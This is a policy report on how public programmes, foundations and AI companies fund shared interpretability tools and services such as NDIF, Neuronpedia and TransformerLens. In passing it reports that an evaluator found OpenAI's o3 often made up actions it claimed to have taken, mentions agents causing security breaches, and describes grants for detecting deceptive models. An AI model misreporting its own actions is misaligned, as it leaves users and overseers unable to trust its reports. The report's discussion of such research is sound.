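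Ordinary allocations of supercomputer time are poorly suited to hosting a model. Heithoff and colleagues tried to run NDIF's software on a German university supercomputer and found that users get time on such machines in limited sessions, whereas a host has to stay online to answer requests whenever they arrive. A lasting partnership with a computing centre is therefore much more useful to a service like NDIF than an ordinary allocation.

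Interpretability also competes with every other use of AI for government support. In its two-year review, NSF highlights NDIF alongside projects on crop pests, radiotherapy for cervical cancer, the security of AI coding assistants, and teaching AI systems to untie knots. The dedicated computing that Bau and colleagues asked for would spare interpretability researchers this competition, but the researchers would have to convince the government that their field deserves special treatment.

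On 1 September 2026, NSF announced an operations centre for NAIRR, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre will run NAIRR's website, support users and move parts of the pilot into a long-term national service. Congress has not given NAIRR permanent legal status, but a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill to do so in 2026. If the bill passes and NAIRR funds engineers as well as computing time, NAIRR would be a natural home for NDIF after April 2028.

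### AI Forge

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration recommended a technology programme covering interpretability, AI control (getting systems to do what people intend) and adversarial robustness (getting them to withstand deliberate attacks). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, would lead the programme in partnership with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the national standards agency.

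DARPA's launch statement of 1 June, *AI Forge* (2026), describes AI Forge as a forum of universities, companies and government agencies that will choose and fund short university projects. Eight leading AI companies and officials from more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies had met in January 2026 to agree on the research problems.

The research agenda, also called DARPA's *AI Forge*, has fifteen challenges, five of them on interpretability:

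- **Causes.** Which internal mechanisms cause a model's decision, and how will they behave under stress?
- **Long failures.** Why did a system fail after a long series of steps, if nobody can look at its internals?
- **Automation.** How can software produce explanations for different users and types of data, and check that the explanations are true?
- **Agents.** Why did an AI agent choose a goal, make a plan or use a tool?
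- **Science.** How can people judge AI-generated research that goes beyond what human experts know?

The challenge on causes is closest to the work that NDIF supports, because testing for causes usually means changing activations. The challenge on long failures explicitly rules out access to internals, and a team could work on the challenge on science without that access. AI Forge's spending on interpretability will therefore fund a lot of work that doesn't need shared infrastructure.

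DARPA argues that companies leave problems specific to national security "underfunded and under-explored" because these problems "lack immediate commercial payoff". It wants public money to pay for the risky early research, after which companies might invest in the most promising directions.

The argument is more convincing for some challenges than for others. Companies have little commercial reason to stop an agent from leaking data between networks with different levels of secrecy, which is one of the problems under AI control. They have a strong reason to find out why an agent failed, and OpenAI's leaders approached Goodfire after their own agents caused security breaches. DARPA gives reasons for its claim but no figures for industry spending. The companies that helped draw up the list may well agree with DARPA, but they also benefit if the government pays for research they can use.

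On its *AI Forge* web page, DARPA tries to recruit AI companies by telling them that taking part in the programme will improve their credibility in national security and let them use "the brainpower of the nation's top university talent".

DARPA expected to fund several projects a year through its AI Forge programme, each lasting up to a year and costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more, according to its request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026). The first call for proposals set a lower ceiling of $1.5 million, including overheads, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the programme and pays the universities as subcontractors. A governing council picks the winners after a day of pitches.

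If overheads add 50% to a project's other costs, a $1.5 million award leaves $1 million for research. That would pay for six or seven people for a year at the $150,000 assumed earlier for a university engineer. Computing comes on top of the award, and AI Forge sets no fixed limit on it. Together, the money and computing would be enough for a team to build something like the first Gemma Scope, if the council wanted to fund it. DARPA says it will judge AI Forge partly by whether it leads to shared tools, but none of the five interpretability challenges is directly about building them.

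Nearly 130 universities answered DARPA's request for information, and by late August 2026 the forum had 129 member institutions and no active projects. The first round of applications then closed. DARPA revises the challenges about every six months, and the second list has a new area, AI assurance, which includes a challenge on checking scientific results that human experts can't easily judge (GovSignals). A university that missed the first round may therefore have to adapt its idea to a different list.

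DARPA's AI Forge promises university researchers "frontier-scale compute and models", but DARPA could keep that promise without any developer letting them look inside a closed model, which is the access they lack. DARPA asks applicants to estimate how much cloud computing or how many "model credits" they need, and credits normally pay for a model's answers, not its activations.

Teams that need access to a model's internals could each rent GPUs and load an open-weight model, but doing this separately would recreate the waste that NDIF avoids. AI Forge could instead pay NDIF to host models for all of them. Northeastern is one of the 129 members, but a university may submit only one proposal per round across all the challenges. NDIF's staff would first have to get Northeastern to choose their proposal, or join another university's team.

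### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs a fund called the Alignment Project. The fund was worth more than £27 million in February 2026, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The institute awarded the fund's first grants to 60 projects in eight countries and planned to open a second round that summer.

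The average grant was about £450,000 if the first round used the whole £27 million, and less if the institute held money back for the second round. Grantees also get computing power and advice from the institute's scientists, so a project doesn't have to spend its whole grant on GPUs.

The fund covers alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Alignment is much broader than interpretability, so counting the full £27 million as interpretability funding would greatly overstate the amount. If a tenth of the money went to interpretability, for example, that would be £2.7 million, or about six average projects. Only part of that work would be building shared tools.

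The fund collects money from companies that benefit from the research. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also support the fund, along with the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, the Australian government's AI Safety Institute and public research bodies in Canada and the UK. A joint fund makes free-riding a little harder, because the list of contributors is public and a company may not want to be missing from it. No single company has to pay alone for research that helps all of them.

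Contributions are voluntary and small for the companies that make them. Even at $1.40 to the pound, OpenAI's £5.6 million is less than 0.1% of its projected spending on research compute for 2025. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research, said that the field needs independent teams that test different assumptions. An outside fund can support such teams better than a company's own laboratory, though teams that depend on the fund for their next grant may become less willing to criticise its contributors.

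### A European version of NDIF

Researchers in Europe can run NDIF's software on their own hardware, but they need a US affiliation or collaborator to use NDIF's GPUs. Heithoff and colleagues set up eDIF, the European Deep Inference Fabric, at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany to find out whether European universities could run a similar service. They tested it from 12 May to 25 June 2025.

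The project was part of a master's programme and ran on eight GPUs. Twenty-nine researchers applied and 16 took part, coming from the UK, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Austria and France. They mostly studied how changing activations affects a model's output, or translated activations at different layers into likely next words.

Users who gave feedback rated the service's ease of use at 4.2 out of 5, and all of them wanted a permanent service in Europe. About half thought it had saved them 10% to 30% of their time, and another third put the saving at 30% to 50%. However, Heithoff and colleagues note that few participants gave feedback. The published percentages would fit just six respondents (83.3%, for instance, is five out of six), and the most satisfied users may have been the most likely to reply.

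People's actual use of the system is better evidence. They mainly used GPT-2 and an 8-billion-parameter model, and only occasionally the 70-billion-parameter one. A laboratory with one good GPU could run either of the first two itself, which suggests that some researchers value a shared service for its convenience as much as for its size. This usage doesn't show that demand for large models is weak, since the pilot lasted only six weeks and people often test an experiment on a small model first. Users asked for both larger models and more small ones such as Qwen and Gemma 3.

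eDIF's users complained mainly about reliability and speed. Experiments sometimes stopped halfway, and downloading activations could take up to half an hour. Processing the activations on the server would avoid many of these downloads, but users still lacked some of the tools for this, such as a way to train SAEs remotely.

Friedrich-Alexander University also lent eDIF a machine with eight AMD chips, each with 192 gigabytes of memory. NDIF's software was written for Nvidia chips, but Heithoff and colleagues got it to run with fairly small changes, and they hosted Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at the university. A host that can use either company's chips has more choice when one of them becomes expensive. The university helped without a formal agreement, and a permanent service can't rely on that kind of arrangement.

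The universities involved have promised to keep the original server running for selected users. When Heithoff and colleagues wrote, eDIF was still negotiating for newer GPUs and looking for money. The only grant proposals they mention submitting were for interfaces that let people run experiments without writing code, not for running the service. Funders often prefer new features to upkeep, and applicants write their proposals to match that preference.

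### What each programme pays for

| Programme | What it funds | Money | Computing | Length | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDIF grant | Hosted models, a library, training | $9 million announced | DeltaAI and NAIRR, in kind | Four years, to April 2028 | Hosted models: users with a US affiliation or collaborator. Library: anyone |
| NAIRR | Access to computers, data and models for all fields | Support mostly in kind | From public and private partners | Pilot since 2024, no permanent legal status | US researchers, teachers and students |
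| AI Forge | University research projects | Up to $1.5 million each in the first round | Cloud or model credits on top | 12 months | US universities and military academies |
| Alignment Project | Alignment research projects | More than £27 million in total | Included | First grants in February 2026 | First-round projects in eight countries |
| eDIF | Hosted models | Support from its universities | Eight GPUs, plus a borrowed machine | Six-week pilot, server kept running | Researchers in Europe |

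Of these awards, only NDIF's pays for several layers of shared infrastructure over several years. The Alignment Project and AI Forge may have more money in total, but they spend it on projects, which could include a new suite of SAEs. They are less suited to funding the upkeep of a library or a database such as Neuronpedia, because maintenance rarely counts as a research result.

### Weaknesses and replies

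A 12-month AI Forge project barely leaves time to hire people. DARPA knows this and asked universities whether they had ever signed a similar contract within 30 days. Fast contracts help a project start on time, but the staff still need new jobs when it ends, and they take their knowledge of the software with them.

AI changes quickly, so long commitments may pay for the wrong thing. This is a good argument for funding trained tools such as SAEs one at a time, but not for giving short grants to hosts and general libraries, which outlast any single model.

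AI Forge requires project leaders to be US citizens or permanent residents. Researchers who are neither can take part, even as technical leads, but they need government approval first. NDIF limits use of its GPUs to people with a US connection, and eDIF accepted only researchers in Europe.

A government can reasonably ration scarce GPUs in this way, since its taxpayers pay for them. Restricting who may lead a project is harder to justify on those grounds, because it can exclude the best person without saving money. DARPA's reason is presumably security. AI Forge limits the damage by asking teams to release their results under permissive open-source licences, so researchers in any country should be able to use the good tools that teams build.

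National hosts also duplicate each other's work. A second host needs its own engineers, who cost $0.3 million or more a year, and eDIF's engineers had to solve many practical problems themselves. But a second host is also a backup. If NDIF lost its funding in 2028, a well-funded eDIF could at least maintain the software and serve some of the same researchers.

**Security priorities.** Of the 13 government sponsors that GovSignals lists for AI Forge, 11 are military or intelligence bodies. They want explanations that help an operator in the field, so their funding may favour quick diagnostic tools over basic research or the concerns of hospitals and courts. Some researchers will also refuse to work on military problems.

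However, much of the science is the same for military and civilian uses. A method that shows what caused a model's decision should work on a medical model too, and DARPA expects its research to help the wider field. Some people who work on alignment also want the military to use their results. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a LessWrong post that shared the programme manager's letter, called the project a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military systems. This is a serious argument for the programme, because an army that deploys AI without understanding it is dangerous to everybody. The programme still leaves civilian needs to other funders.

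**Political risk.** A project justified in one administration's terms can lose support under the next. In 2024, NSF said that NDIF matched the aims of the Biden administration's executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. A year later, the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI, dropping "safety". In 2026, NIST also renamed the institute's consortium of about 280 organisations and changed its scope (FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*).

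Federal support for interpretability has so far held up well under the new administration. NSF had committed more than two-thirds of NDIF's $9 million by August 2025, seven months into the administration, and was still presenting NDIF as a success of American AI policy in 2026. The Action Plan made interpretability a national priority in July 2025, and DARPA justifies AI Forge by national security and American dominance in AI. Four months before the plan, Bau and colleagues put "dominance" in the title of their proposal and presented NDIF as a way to maintain that dominance. Supporters can evidently find arguments that appeal to either party, but NDIF still needs a decision on new money well before April 2028, because its engineers will start looking for other jobs long before the grant runs out.

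## Grants from foundations and AI companies

Neuronpedia and TransformerLens, two widely used interpretability tools, have both relied on donations to keep going. The known donations are small, and some covered only a few months. Foundations now give large sums to AI safety, but most of their programmes pay for new research. AI companies often give credits for their own products instead of money.

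### Four kinds of support

A project grant pays for an agreed piece of work, such as training a suite of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Core support pays an organisation's running costs and lets it decide how to spend the money. A prize rewards work already done. Compute credits pay for time on a company's computers or for queries to its models.

One donor may make several kinds of grant. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists three grants in 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a large foundation called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Epoch received $2.74 million in March for a public tracker of data centres, $600,000 in July for computing, and $22.7 million in October for general support. It has to spend the March grant on the tracker, but it can use the October grant to repair an old database, replace an engineer who leaves or start something new.

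| Support | What the recipient can build | What the recipient can maintain |
|---|---|---|
| Project grant | The tool or study in the proposal | Little, unless the budget includes upkeep |
| Core support | Whatever it thinks most useful | Staff, servers and old code, while the money lasts |
| Prize | Only what it can afford before it wins | Anything, but nobody can plan on winning |
| Compute credits | Experiments on the supplier's service | Nothing that needs a salary |

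Core support of $450,000 could pay one maintainer of a shared library for three years, at the $150,000 a year assumed earlier for a university engineer. If the same money came as a one-year project grant, it might produce a much better library but leave no money to pay anyone to maintain it.

### Who has paid for Neuronpedia

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023. Its first donation was $2,500, according to Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*. Manifund is a website where people post projects for donors to fund. It also gives some people, called regrantors, a budget to award as they see fit. One of them, Austin Chen, gave Lin the $2,500 as a reward for the working demonstration Lin had already built. Chen thought the work would cost $10,000 to $20,000 on the open market, four to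 eight times the reward.

Lin then won $25,000 from another funder. By 9 February 2024 he had spent all his grants and was paying for the site himself.

Lin asked for $250,000 to run Neuronpedia for a year. Servers and databases would take $3,000 to $5,000 a month, less than a quarter of the total. His living costs and taxes made up 60% to 70%, and contractors most of the rest. He was working more than 70 hours a week and doing all the programming, design and repairs. He described the budget as close to the minimum needed to keep the site running, and it matches the low estimate above for a database and its interface.

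The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks from AI and other global threats, later helped with a grant of undisclosed size. In late 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) recommended $133,000 in general support for Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, or about six months of Lin's earlier budget. The fund warns that some recommended grants may never go through, but Lin (2025) thanked it for its support in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, so at least some of the money probably arrived.

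Google DeepMind's release of Gemma Scope added to Neuronpedia's costs. Decode wanted to make 40 million feature pages for the suite, each with example text and a machine-written label. Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards* describes a grant for this work alone. Decode had finished about 20% of the pages and expected to spend the whole grant on computing, leaving nothing to keep the pages online. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had suggested that Decode apply and expected to fund at least part of the grant.

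In Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research projects*, Nanda explains that he also fully funded a replacement when Decode's main researcher left. He thought Lin was an excellent engineer who needed a colleague with a research background.

Engineering time was still scarce in 2025. Each research group that worked with Neuronpedia needed new features, and Decode couldn't build them fast enough. It paused most major changes for two months to prepare the code for public release. Lin hoped researchers would then build the technical parts themselves and leave the interface to Decode, though he expected Decode to keep doing most of the work at first.

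Neuronpedia is still active, and in November 2026 it announced pages for 8.6 million neurons from nine models. Its *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* name Lin as its primary contributor and the charity Ashgro as its fiscal sponsor, which receives donations on its behalf. Neuronpedia lists Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic and Manifund among its supporters, but doesn't say how much they gave or how long the money will last. Small donations are unlikely to replace this funding, since *Decode*, the project's public donation page, shows one donor.

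### Who has paid for TransformerLens

Nanda created TransformerLens, a library for reading and changing activations, but no longer runs it. According to a supporter's comment on Manifund's *TransformerLens bridge funding*, more than 500 public code repositories depend on it, including some from Meta, METR and Apollo Research.

In 2025, the maintainer, Bryce Meyer, asked for $10,000 for two months of his own work and $3,000 for a contributor he was mentoring. A total of $30,000 would have supported him for the rest of the year. Meyer's rate equals $60,000 a year, or 40% of the salary assumed here for a university engineer. Nanda, who had suggested that Meyer apply, funded the two months. Nanda declared a conflict of interest because he had created the library and some of his own projects would benefit from the work. Meyer later reported that he had funding for full-time development until the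 end of the year.

He used the time to fix the library's biggest maintenance problem. Earlier versions contained a rewritten copy of every model design they supported. Each new design therefore took a lot of programming and added a new source of errors, and support for new models fell behind. The new version leaves a model's original code in place and connects to it through an adapter, which is much less work to write. Larson (2026) reports in *TransformerLens 3.0* that the new version supports 48 designs, up from about two dozen model families when version 2.0 came out.

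By then Meyer had needed to step back. Jonah Larson, a software engineer who knew him from a previous job, became the main maintainer in February 2026 and released version 3.0 in April. In the announcement, Larson thanks many contributors but mentions no funder. The handover went smoothly partly because Larson had been working on the library since the previous autumn. A project that pays its maintainer a few months at a time can't count on having a successor who already knows the code.

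At release, the new system couldn't yet split a model across several GPUs, so the university group couldn't have used it to run Llama 3.1 405B. Larson hoped to add that feature within three months.

### Transluce's mix of donations and contracts

Transluce, one of the outside groups now assessing OpenAI's models, is a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for examining AI systems. It released a public interface for inspecting a model's internals and a system that writes descriptions of neurons. Users have downloaded the system more than 12,000 times. Unlike Neuronpedia, Transluce has substantial income from customers. Manifund's *Transluce fund scalable democratic oversight of AI* puts earned revenue at about 20% of Transluce's funding and lists the lab as a past contractor to the EU AI Office, which enforces parts of the EU's AI law.

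Transluce aimed to raise $11 million for the year, including $2 million through Manifund. It planned to spend 60% on expanding its existing research, with ten times as much computing and a dedicated infrastructure team. Interpretability is only part of that research. Docent, its best-known tool, analyses records of what AI agents did and doesn't need their activations. More than 25 organisations have used it, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

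Customers will pay for a tool that helps them test their own agents. They have less reason to pay for neuron descriptions that anyone can download, so donations matter more for those. Transluce hopes to become a sustainable business, but it also wants donors to subsidise public work that customers wouldn't choose to fund.

### What foundations have offered and paid

Schmidt Sciences, which also supports the Alignment Project, ran a 2026 call for proposals dedicated to interpretability. Grants range from $300,000 to $1 million and last one to three years. Applications closed on 26 May, with decisions due in the summer. Schmidt calls this a pilot that could lead to "a significantly larger investment" if it shows meaningful progress. The call gives the size of the grants on offer, but not the total budget or how much Schmidt has paid.

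The pilot funds methods for detecting deceptive behaviour in language models and for steering models away from it. It would suit the university group well, since Schmidt is looking for cases where a model's output contradicts what it internally represents as true. Methods have to beat alternatives that don't use the model's parameters. This is a sensible test of whether interpretability is useful, but it makes the pilot a poor source of money for general tools. Schmidt won't fund research on SAE designs unless it measures their effect on monitoring or steering, or general-purpose auditing techniques unless they are also tested on deception.

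Schmidt lets applicants choose between money for computing and time on its own machines. It also limits indirect costs, such as a university's charge for buildings and administration, to 10%. At least $900,000 of a $1 million grant would therefore go to the project, nearly as much as the estimate above for a $1.5 million AI Forge award. But the limit also leaves universities with less money for indirect costs, which sometimes include shared computing staff.

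Coefficient Giving supports a much wider range of work. Its 2025 call for technical AI safety research offered roughly $40 million across 21 research areas, with more available if the proposals were good enough, according to Longterm Wiki, a site that collects and checks facts about AI funders. Divided evenly, that would be $1.9 million per area. The foundation's past spending suggests interpretability might not get a large share. Longterm Wiki lists $28 million in technical safety grants for 2024, of which 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks, leaving about $9 million for everything else, including interpretability.

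Some of Open Philanthropy's grants have supported people who build shared tools or teach others to use them. Longterm Wiki's *Northeastern University — Large Language Model Interpretability Research (2024)* records $1,095,017 over two years for research by David Bau, who runs NDIF. That is about $550,000 a year, a quarter of the annual value of the US National Science Foundation's grant for NDIF, but it funds Bau's research rather than the service. An earlier grant to Northeastern, in September 2023, was for $116,072 (Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research*). Open Philanthropy also recommended $737,000 over two years for a group led by Atticus Geiger, including support for open course materials and a mentoring programme (*Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group interpretability work*).

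All three together come to less than $2 million. Coefficient Giving has since made a grant of $160 million, its largest for AI safety and almost eighteen times NSF's grant for NDIF. It went to an organisation formed when Timaeus, a group that studies how a model's internal structure develops during training, merged with another called Resolution. Not all of the money is for interpretability, and the part that is may pay for the organisation's own research instead of tools for others. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* points out that Timaeus began with $143,000 from four regrantors in August 2023, which shows that small early grants can lead to a very large one.

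The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gives mostly core support. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommended $34.33 million, but only $6.15 million had reached recipients when the list was published. Another $9.7 million depended on recipients finding other donors to match it. Timaeus, for instance, had to raise money elsewhere to collect $206,000 of its $276,000. Core support can be uncertain from one year to the next, and neither Decode Research nor Transluce is on the 2025 list. The fund expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million in its 2026 round (Survival and Flourishing Fund).

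Smaller funds can be quicker, but their priorities change too. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* typically offers $30,000 to $100,000, plus computing and office space in San Francisco or Berlin. A grant of that size would have covered Meyer's two months several times over. However, the 2026 call is for local computing, coordination and accountability, and science done with AI, so a maintainer of an interpretability library would struggle to qualify. EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, is starting a new fund for AI and argues that donors should sharply increase their spending on AI.

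| Programme | Offered or recommended | Awarded or paid | For interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences pilot, 2026 | $0.3–1 million per project | Decisions due in summer 2026 | All, if related to deception |
| Coefficient Giving call, 2025 | About $40 million | Depends on the proposals it accepted | Part of 21 areas |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | $34.33 million | $6.15 million by the announcement | A small part |
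| Foresight Institute, 2026 | $30,000–$100,000 per project | Applications closed on 31 October | Not a named area |

### Company grants, fellowships and credits

The AI Safety Fund belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The fund has over $10 million and has announced at least two groups of grantees. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says the fund chose the latest group from more than 100 proposals. Their projects include tests of AI in cybersecurity, a study of agents that might carry out harmful tasks, and research on how groups of AI systems punish bad behaviour. Researchers can do this kind of work by giving a model tasks and watching what it does, so even if the fund does a lot for AI safety, it may do very little for interpretability infrastructure.

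OpenAI's Safety Fellowship gives outside researchers a monthly stipend, computing support, mentoring and API credits for using its models. The first fellows started on 14 September 2026, and each has until 5 February 2027 to produce something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* reports that fellows get no access to OpenAI's internal systems. Interpretability isn't among the priority areas, though a fellow could use the computing support to study an open-weight model.

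API credits can't pay for research on a closed model's internals. The university group needs activations to look for a truth direction, but the API returns only text, so even $1 million in credits would buy no activations.

API credits can still help with interpretability of open-weight models, because researchers can use a closed model to label the open models' SAE features. Labelling the first Gemma Scope would cost an estimated $12,000 to $120,000. A company could cover this with credits at little cost to itself, and Decode could then use its cash for salaries.

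Thinking Machines, an AI company that has released open-weight models, offers credits that are closer to what interpretability researchers need. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), published on 24 August, offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning models. The research has to be about the safety of open-weight models, and suggested topics include why training a model on a narrow harmful task can make it behave badly in general, and through which mechanisms. A group could fine-tune a model with the credits and then examine it on its own GPUs, provided it can export the parameters. The credits can't be used to rent GPUs or pay a maintainer, whereas $50,000 in cash would rent an H100 for 11,000 to 18,000 hours or pay a maintainer at Meyer's rate for ten months.

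The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could become a much larger source of money. *AI safety funder bulletin* includes an estimate, apparently for this foundation, based on $130 million in grants so far and plans to give away $1 billion in 2026. The $1 billion is for all causes, but one per cent of it would be more than NSF's entire $9 million grant for NDIF. However, Neuronpedia doesn't list the foundation among its supporters, and the announced plans are not evidence that any of the money will go to interpretability.

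### Do a few donors set the agenda?

Jaan Tallinn is the only funder behind both of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds. Coefficient Giving's main donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. If either Tallinn or Good Ventures stopped funding AI safety, many organisations would be short of money at the same time.

Both funders are trying to reduce this risk. Twelve people evaluated applications in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, and the fund introduced matching partly to bring in other donors. Coefficient Giving more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures, to over $200 million, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Some laboratories already have several large supporters. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, secured commitments of more than $30 million in 2025 from funders including Coefficient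 Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

Funding for shared interpretability tools depends on fewer people. Nanda suggested the applications for the TransformerLens grant, the Gemma Scope pages and Decode's new researcher, and paid for all or part of at least two of them. He was well placed to judge, because he had built one of the tools and often heard complaints about the problem that Meyer wanted to fix. His decisions also seem to have been good. But a maintainer he had never heard of might have found it much harder to get the same money.

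A long list of supporters can also make funding look more diverse than it is. Neuronpedia lists Manifund as a supporter, but Tallinn's 2024 round included recommendations of $90,000 for Manifund and $133,000 for Decode. Matching also requires a small team to spend time on fundraising that it could have spent on its software.

### Do recipients depend on the companies they study?

Anthropic supports Neuronpedia, and much of what Neuronpedia publishes comes from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. When Chen asked for more detail about the Gemma Scope grant, Lin said he had held some back in case Google DeepMind didn't want it made public. He then realised the project was already public and added the details. This is a mild case, since nobody at Google had asked him to keep quiet, but it shows how a small organisation may become cautious about a company it relies on.

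The danger is limited for tools like Neuronpedia because they mostly cover open-weight models. Google can't stop anyone from examining Gemma, and anyone can run their own copy of Neuronpedia if they think the main site leaves something out. Companies have more influence over which models get tools, because they decide what to release and Decode has limited time to add anything else.

Evaluators have a bigger problem, because they may have to publish findings that embarrass a customer. Transluce sells its services and has a pilot with OpenAI, but it tested OpenAI's o3 model before release and reported that o3 often made up actions it claimed to have taken. It also helped write AEF-1, a standard for the access, transparency and independence that outside evaluators should have. These are good signs, although an evaluator can publish one critical report and still avoid questions that would lose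 it a contract. Donations make it easier for Transluce to turn down work, as long as they remain the larger part of its income.

### Do funders prefer new research to maintenance?

Most of the grants above support this criticism. Schmidt wants new methods, OpenAI's fellows have to produce a paper, benchmark or dataset, and the grant for Gemma Scope pages covered only the cost of making them. Even Meyer's request for a few months' pay was mainly a proposal for a new feature.

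Funders could reply that building new features is sometimes a form of maintenance. Meyer's adapters reduced the work of supporting each new model, and Larson is building a tool that uses Claude to write a first draft of an adapter. A funder who had paid only for routine upkeep of the old version might have spent more and left researchers waiting longer to use new models.

This is a good case for paying to redesign a library, but someone still has to maintain it afterwards. After the release, Larson first had to fix bugs and deal with outstanding contributions from users. The layer that keeps old code working with the new version also needs upkeep, so he may remove it in version 4.0. Neuronpedia has to keep its servers running even when it adds nothing new.

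Some funders do give core support for this kind of work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant to Decode was for general support, and Coefficient Giving's $22.7 million for Epoch AI shows that a foundation will give large amounts of core support to an organisation it trusts. Epoch's value may be easier to see than a library's, because Epoch produces widely quoted research as well as databases, while users mostly notice a library when it breaks. A funder that isn't ready to give core support could at least add money for a year or two of hosting and repairs to each grant for a new tool. For a library with one maintainer on Meyer's 2025 pay, that would cost $60,000 a year.

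## Other ways to make beneficiaries pay

AI developers, their customers and the government agencies that buy AI would all gain from better interpretability tools, but shared tools depend heavily on donors and research agencies for upkeep. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that the US government use prizes, tax credits, advance market commitments and its own purchasing power as well as ordinary grants. The alternatives to grants would still use public money, but most would pay for results, products or services instead of proposals. Industry consortia and levies would collect money from developers, and audit rules would make developers buy services they might otherwise do without.

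| Mechanism | Who pays | What triggers payment | Who owns the result | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | Government or donors | Judges choose a winner | The winner, unless the rules require release | Teams without savings can't enter |
| Tax credit | Taxpayers | A company does qualifying research | The company | Companies relabel existing work |
| Advance market commitment | Governments or donors | A tool passes a stated test | The supplier, unless the contract requires release | Suppliers build for the test |
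| First buyer | A government agency | A vendor delivers | The vendor, with a licence for the agency | The tool stays private |
| Procurement preference | A government agency, through higher prices | A more interpretable system wins a contract | The vendor | Nobody can rank the bids |
| Matched consortium | Member companies and government | Companies join | The members, unless the government requires release | Companies hold out |
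| Levy | Developers | Spending on training | Depends on the fund's rules | Companies relabel or move spending |
| Audit rule | Developers | A legal deadline | The developer gets a report, the auditor keeps its methods | Auditors check documents, not models |

All the mechanisms that use federal money would start slowly. The Federation of American Scientists wants the White House's science council to name interpretability a strategic priority in the national plan for AI research. The budget office could then tell agencies such as DARPA and NSF to follow the plan, and those agencies would ask Congress for money. Researchers would receive none of it until Congress passed a budget.

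### Prizes and tax credits

A prize has to be large enough to make up for the chance of losing. Suppose three equally good teams would each spend $2 million on a suite of transcoders for a large open-weight model. With a $5 million prize, each team's expected winnings are about $1.7 million, so entering loses money on average. The prize has to exceed $6 million for the money alone to justify entering. A sponsor can offer less if teams also want the publicity, or if they would have done much of the work anyway.

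Publicity can be a large part of the reward. In *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?*, Watney (2023) told Congress that public leaderboards could push companies to do better on agreed tests of AI models, citing the US government's comparison of face-recognition systems as an example. A leaderboard costs little in prize money, but someone has to maintain the test, and its scores have to be meaningful.

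A tax credit reduces a company's tax bill when it spends money on qualifying work. Suppose the credit is 20% and a developer raises its yearly interpretability spending from $45 million to $50 million because of it. The government gives up $10 million in tax for $5 million of extra research. If the credit applied only to the increase, it would cost $1 million. The credit also gives the company a reason to label other work as interpretability, which is easy because the boundary is vague. For example, debugging a training run can involve looking at activations.

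An ordinary credit also lets the company keep the results to itself. The government could instead offer the credit only for tools that the company publishes. In the earlier example, a developer lost a net $4 million by sharing a tool that cost $30 million to build. A 15% credit that depended on release would be worth $4.5 million, just enough to change the decision.

Tax credits do little for the organisations that maintain most of the shared tools. A charity that owes no income tax gains nothing from a lower tax bill, so Neuronpedia would need a credit paid in cash. The Federation of American Scientists also suggests credits for businesses that adopt interpretable AI. Tax officials would then have to decide which systems are interpretable.

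### How an advance market commitment works

In an advance market commitment, buyers promise to pay for a product that doesn't exist yet if it passes a test written into the contract. For example, a group of agencies and foundations could promise $20 million for a suite of transcoders covering every layer of a 405-billion-parameter open-weight model. To be paid, the supplier would have to publish a suite that passes the test by a fixed date.

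A team will take the job if

*p* × *R* > *C*

where *p* is its chance of passing, *R* the promised payment and *C* the cost of the work. If the team expects to spend $8 million and thinks it has a 60% chance, the expected payment is $12 million and the project is worth doing. At a promised $12 million, the expected payment falls to $7.2 million and the team stays out. The lowest promise that would attract it is about $13.3 million.

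A grant would cost the funder the $8 million whether or not the team succeeded, which also works out at $13.3 million per working suite. A $20 million commitment is therefore an expensive way to hire a team the funder already trusts. It makes more sense when the funder can't tell which of several teams will succeed, or suspects that all of them are too optimistic.

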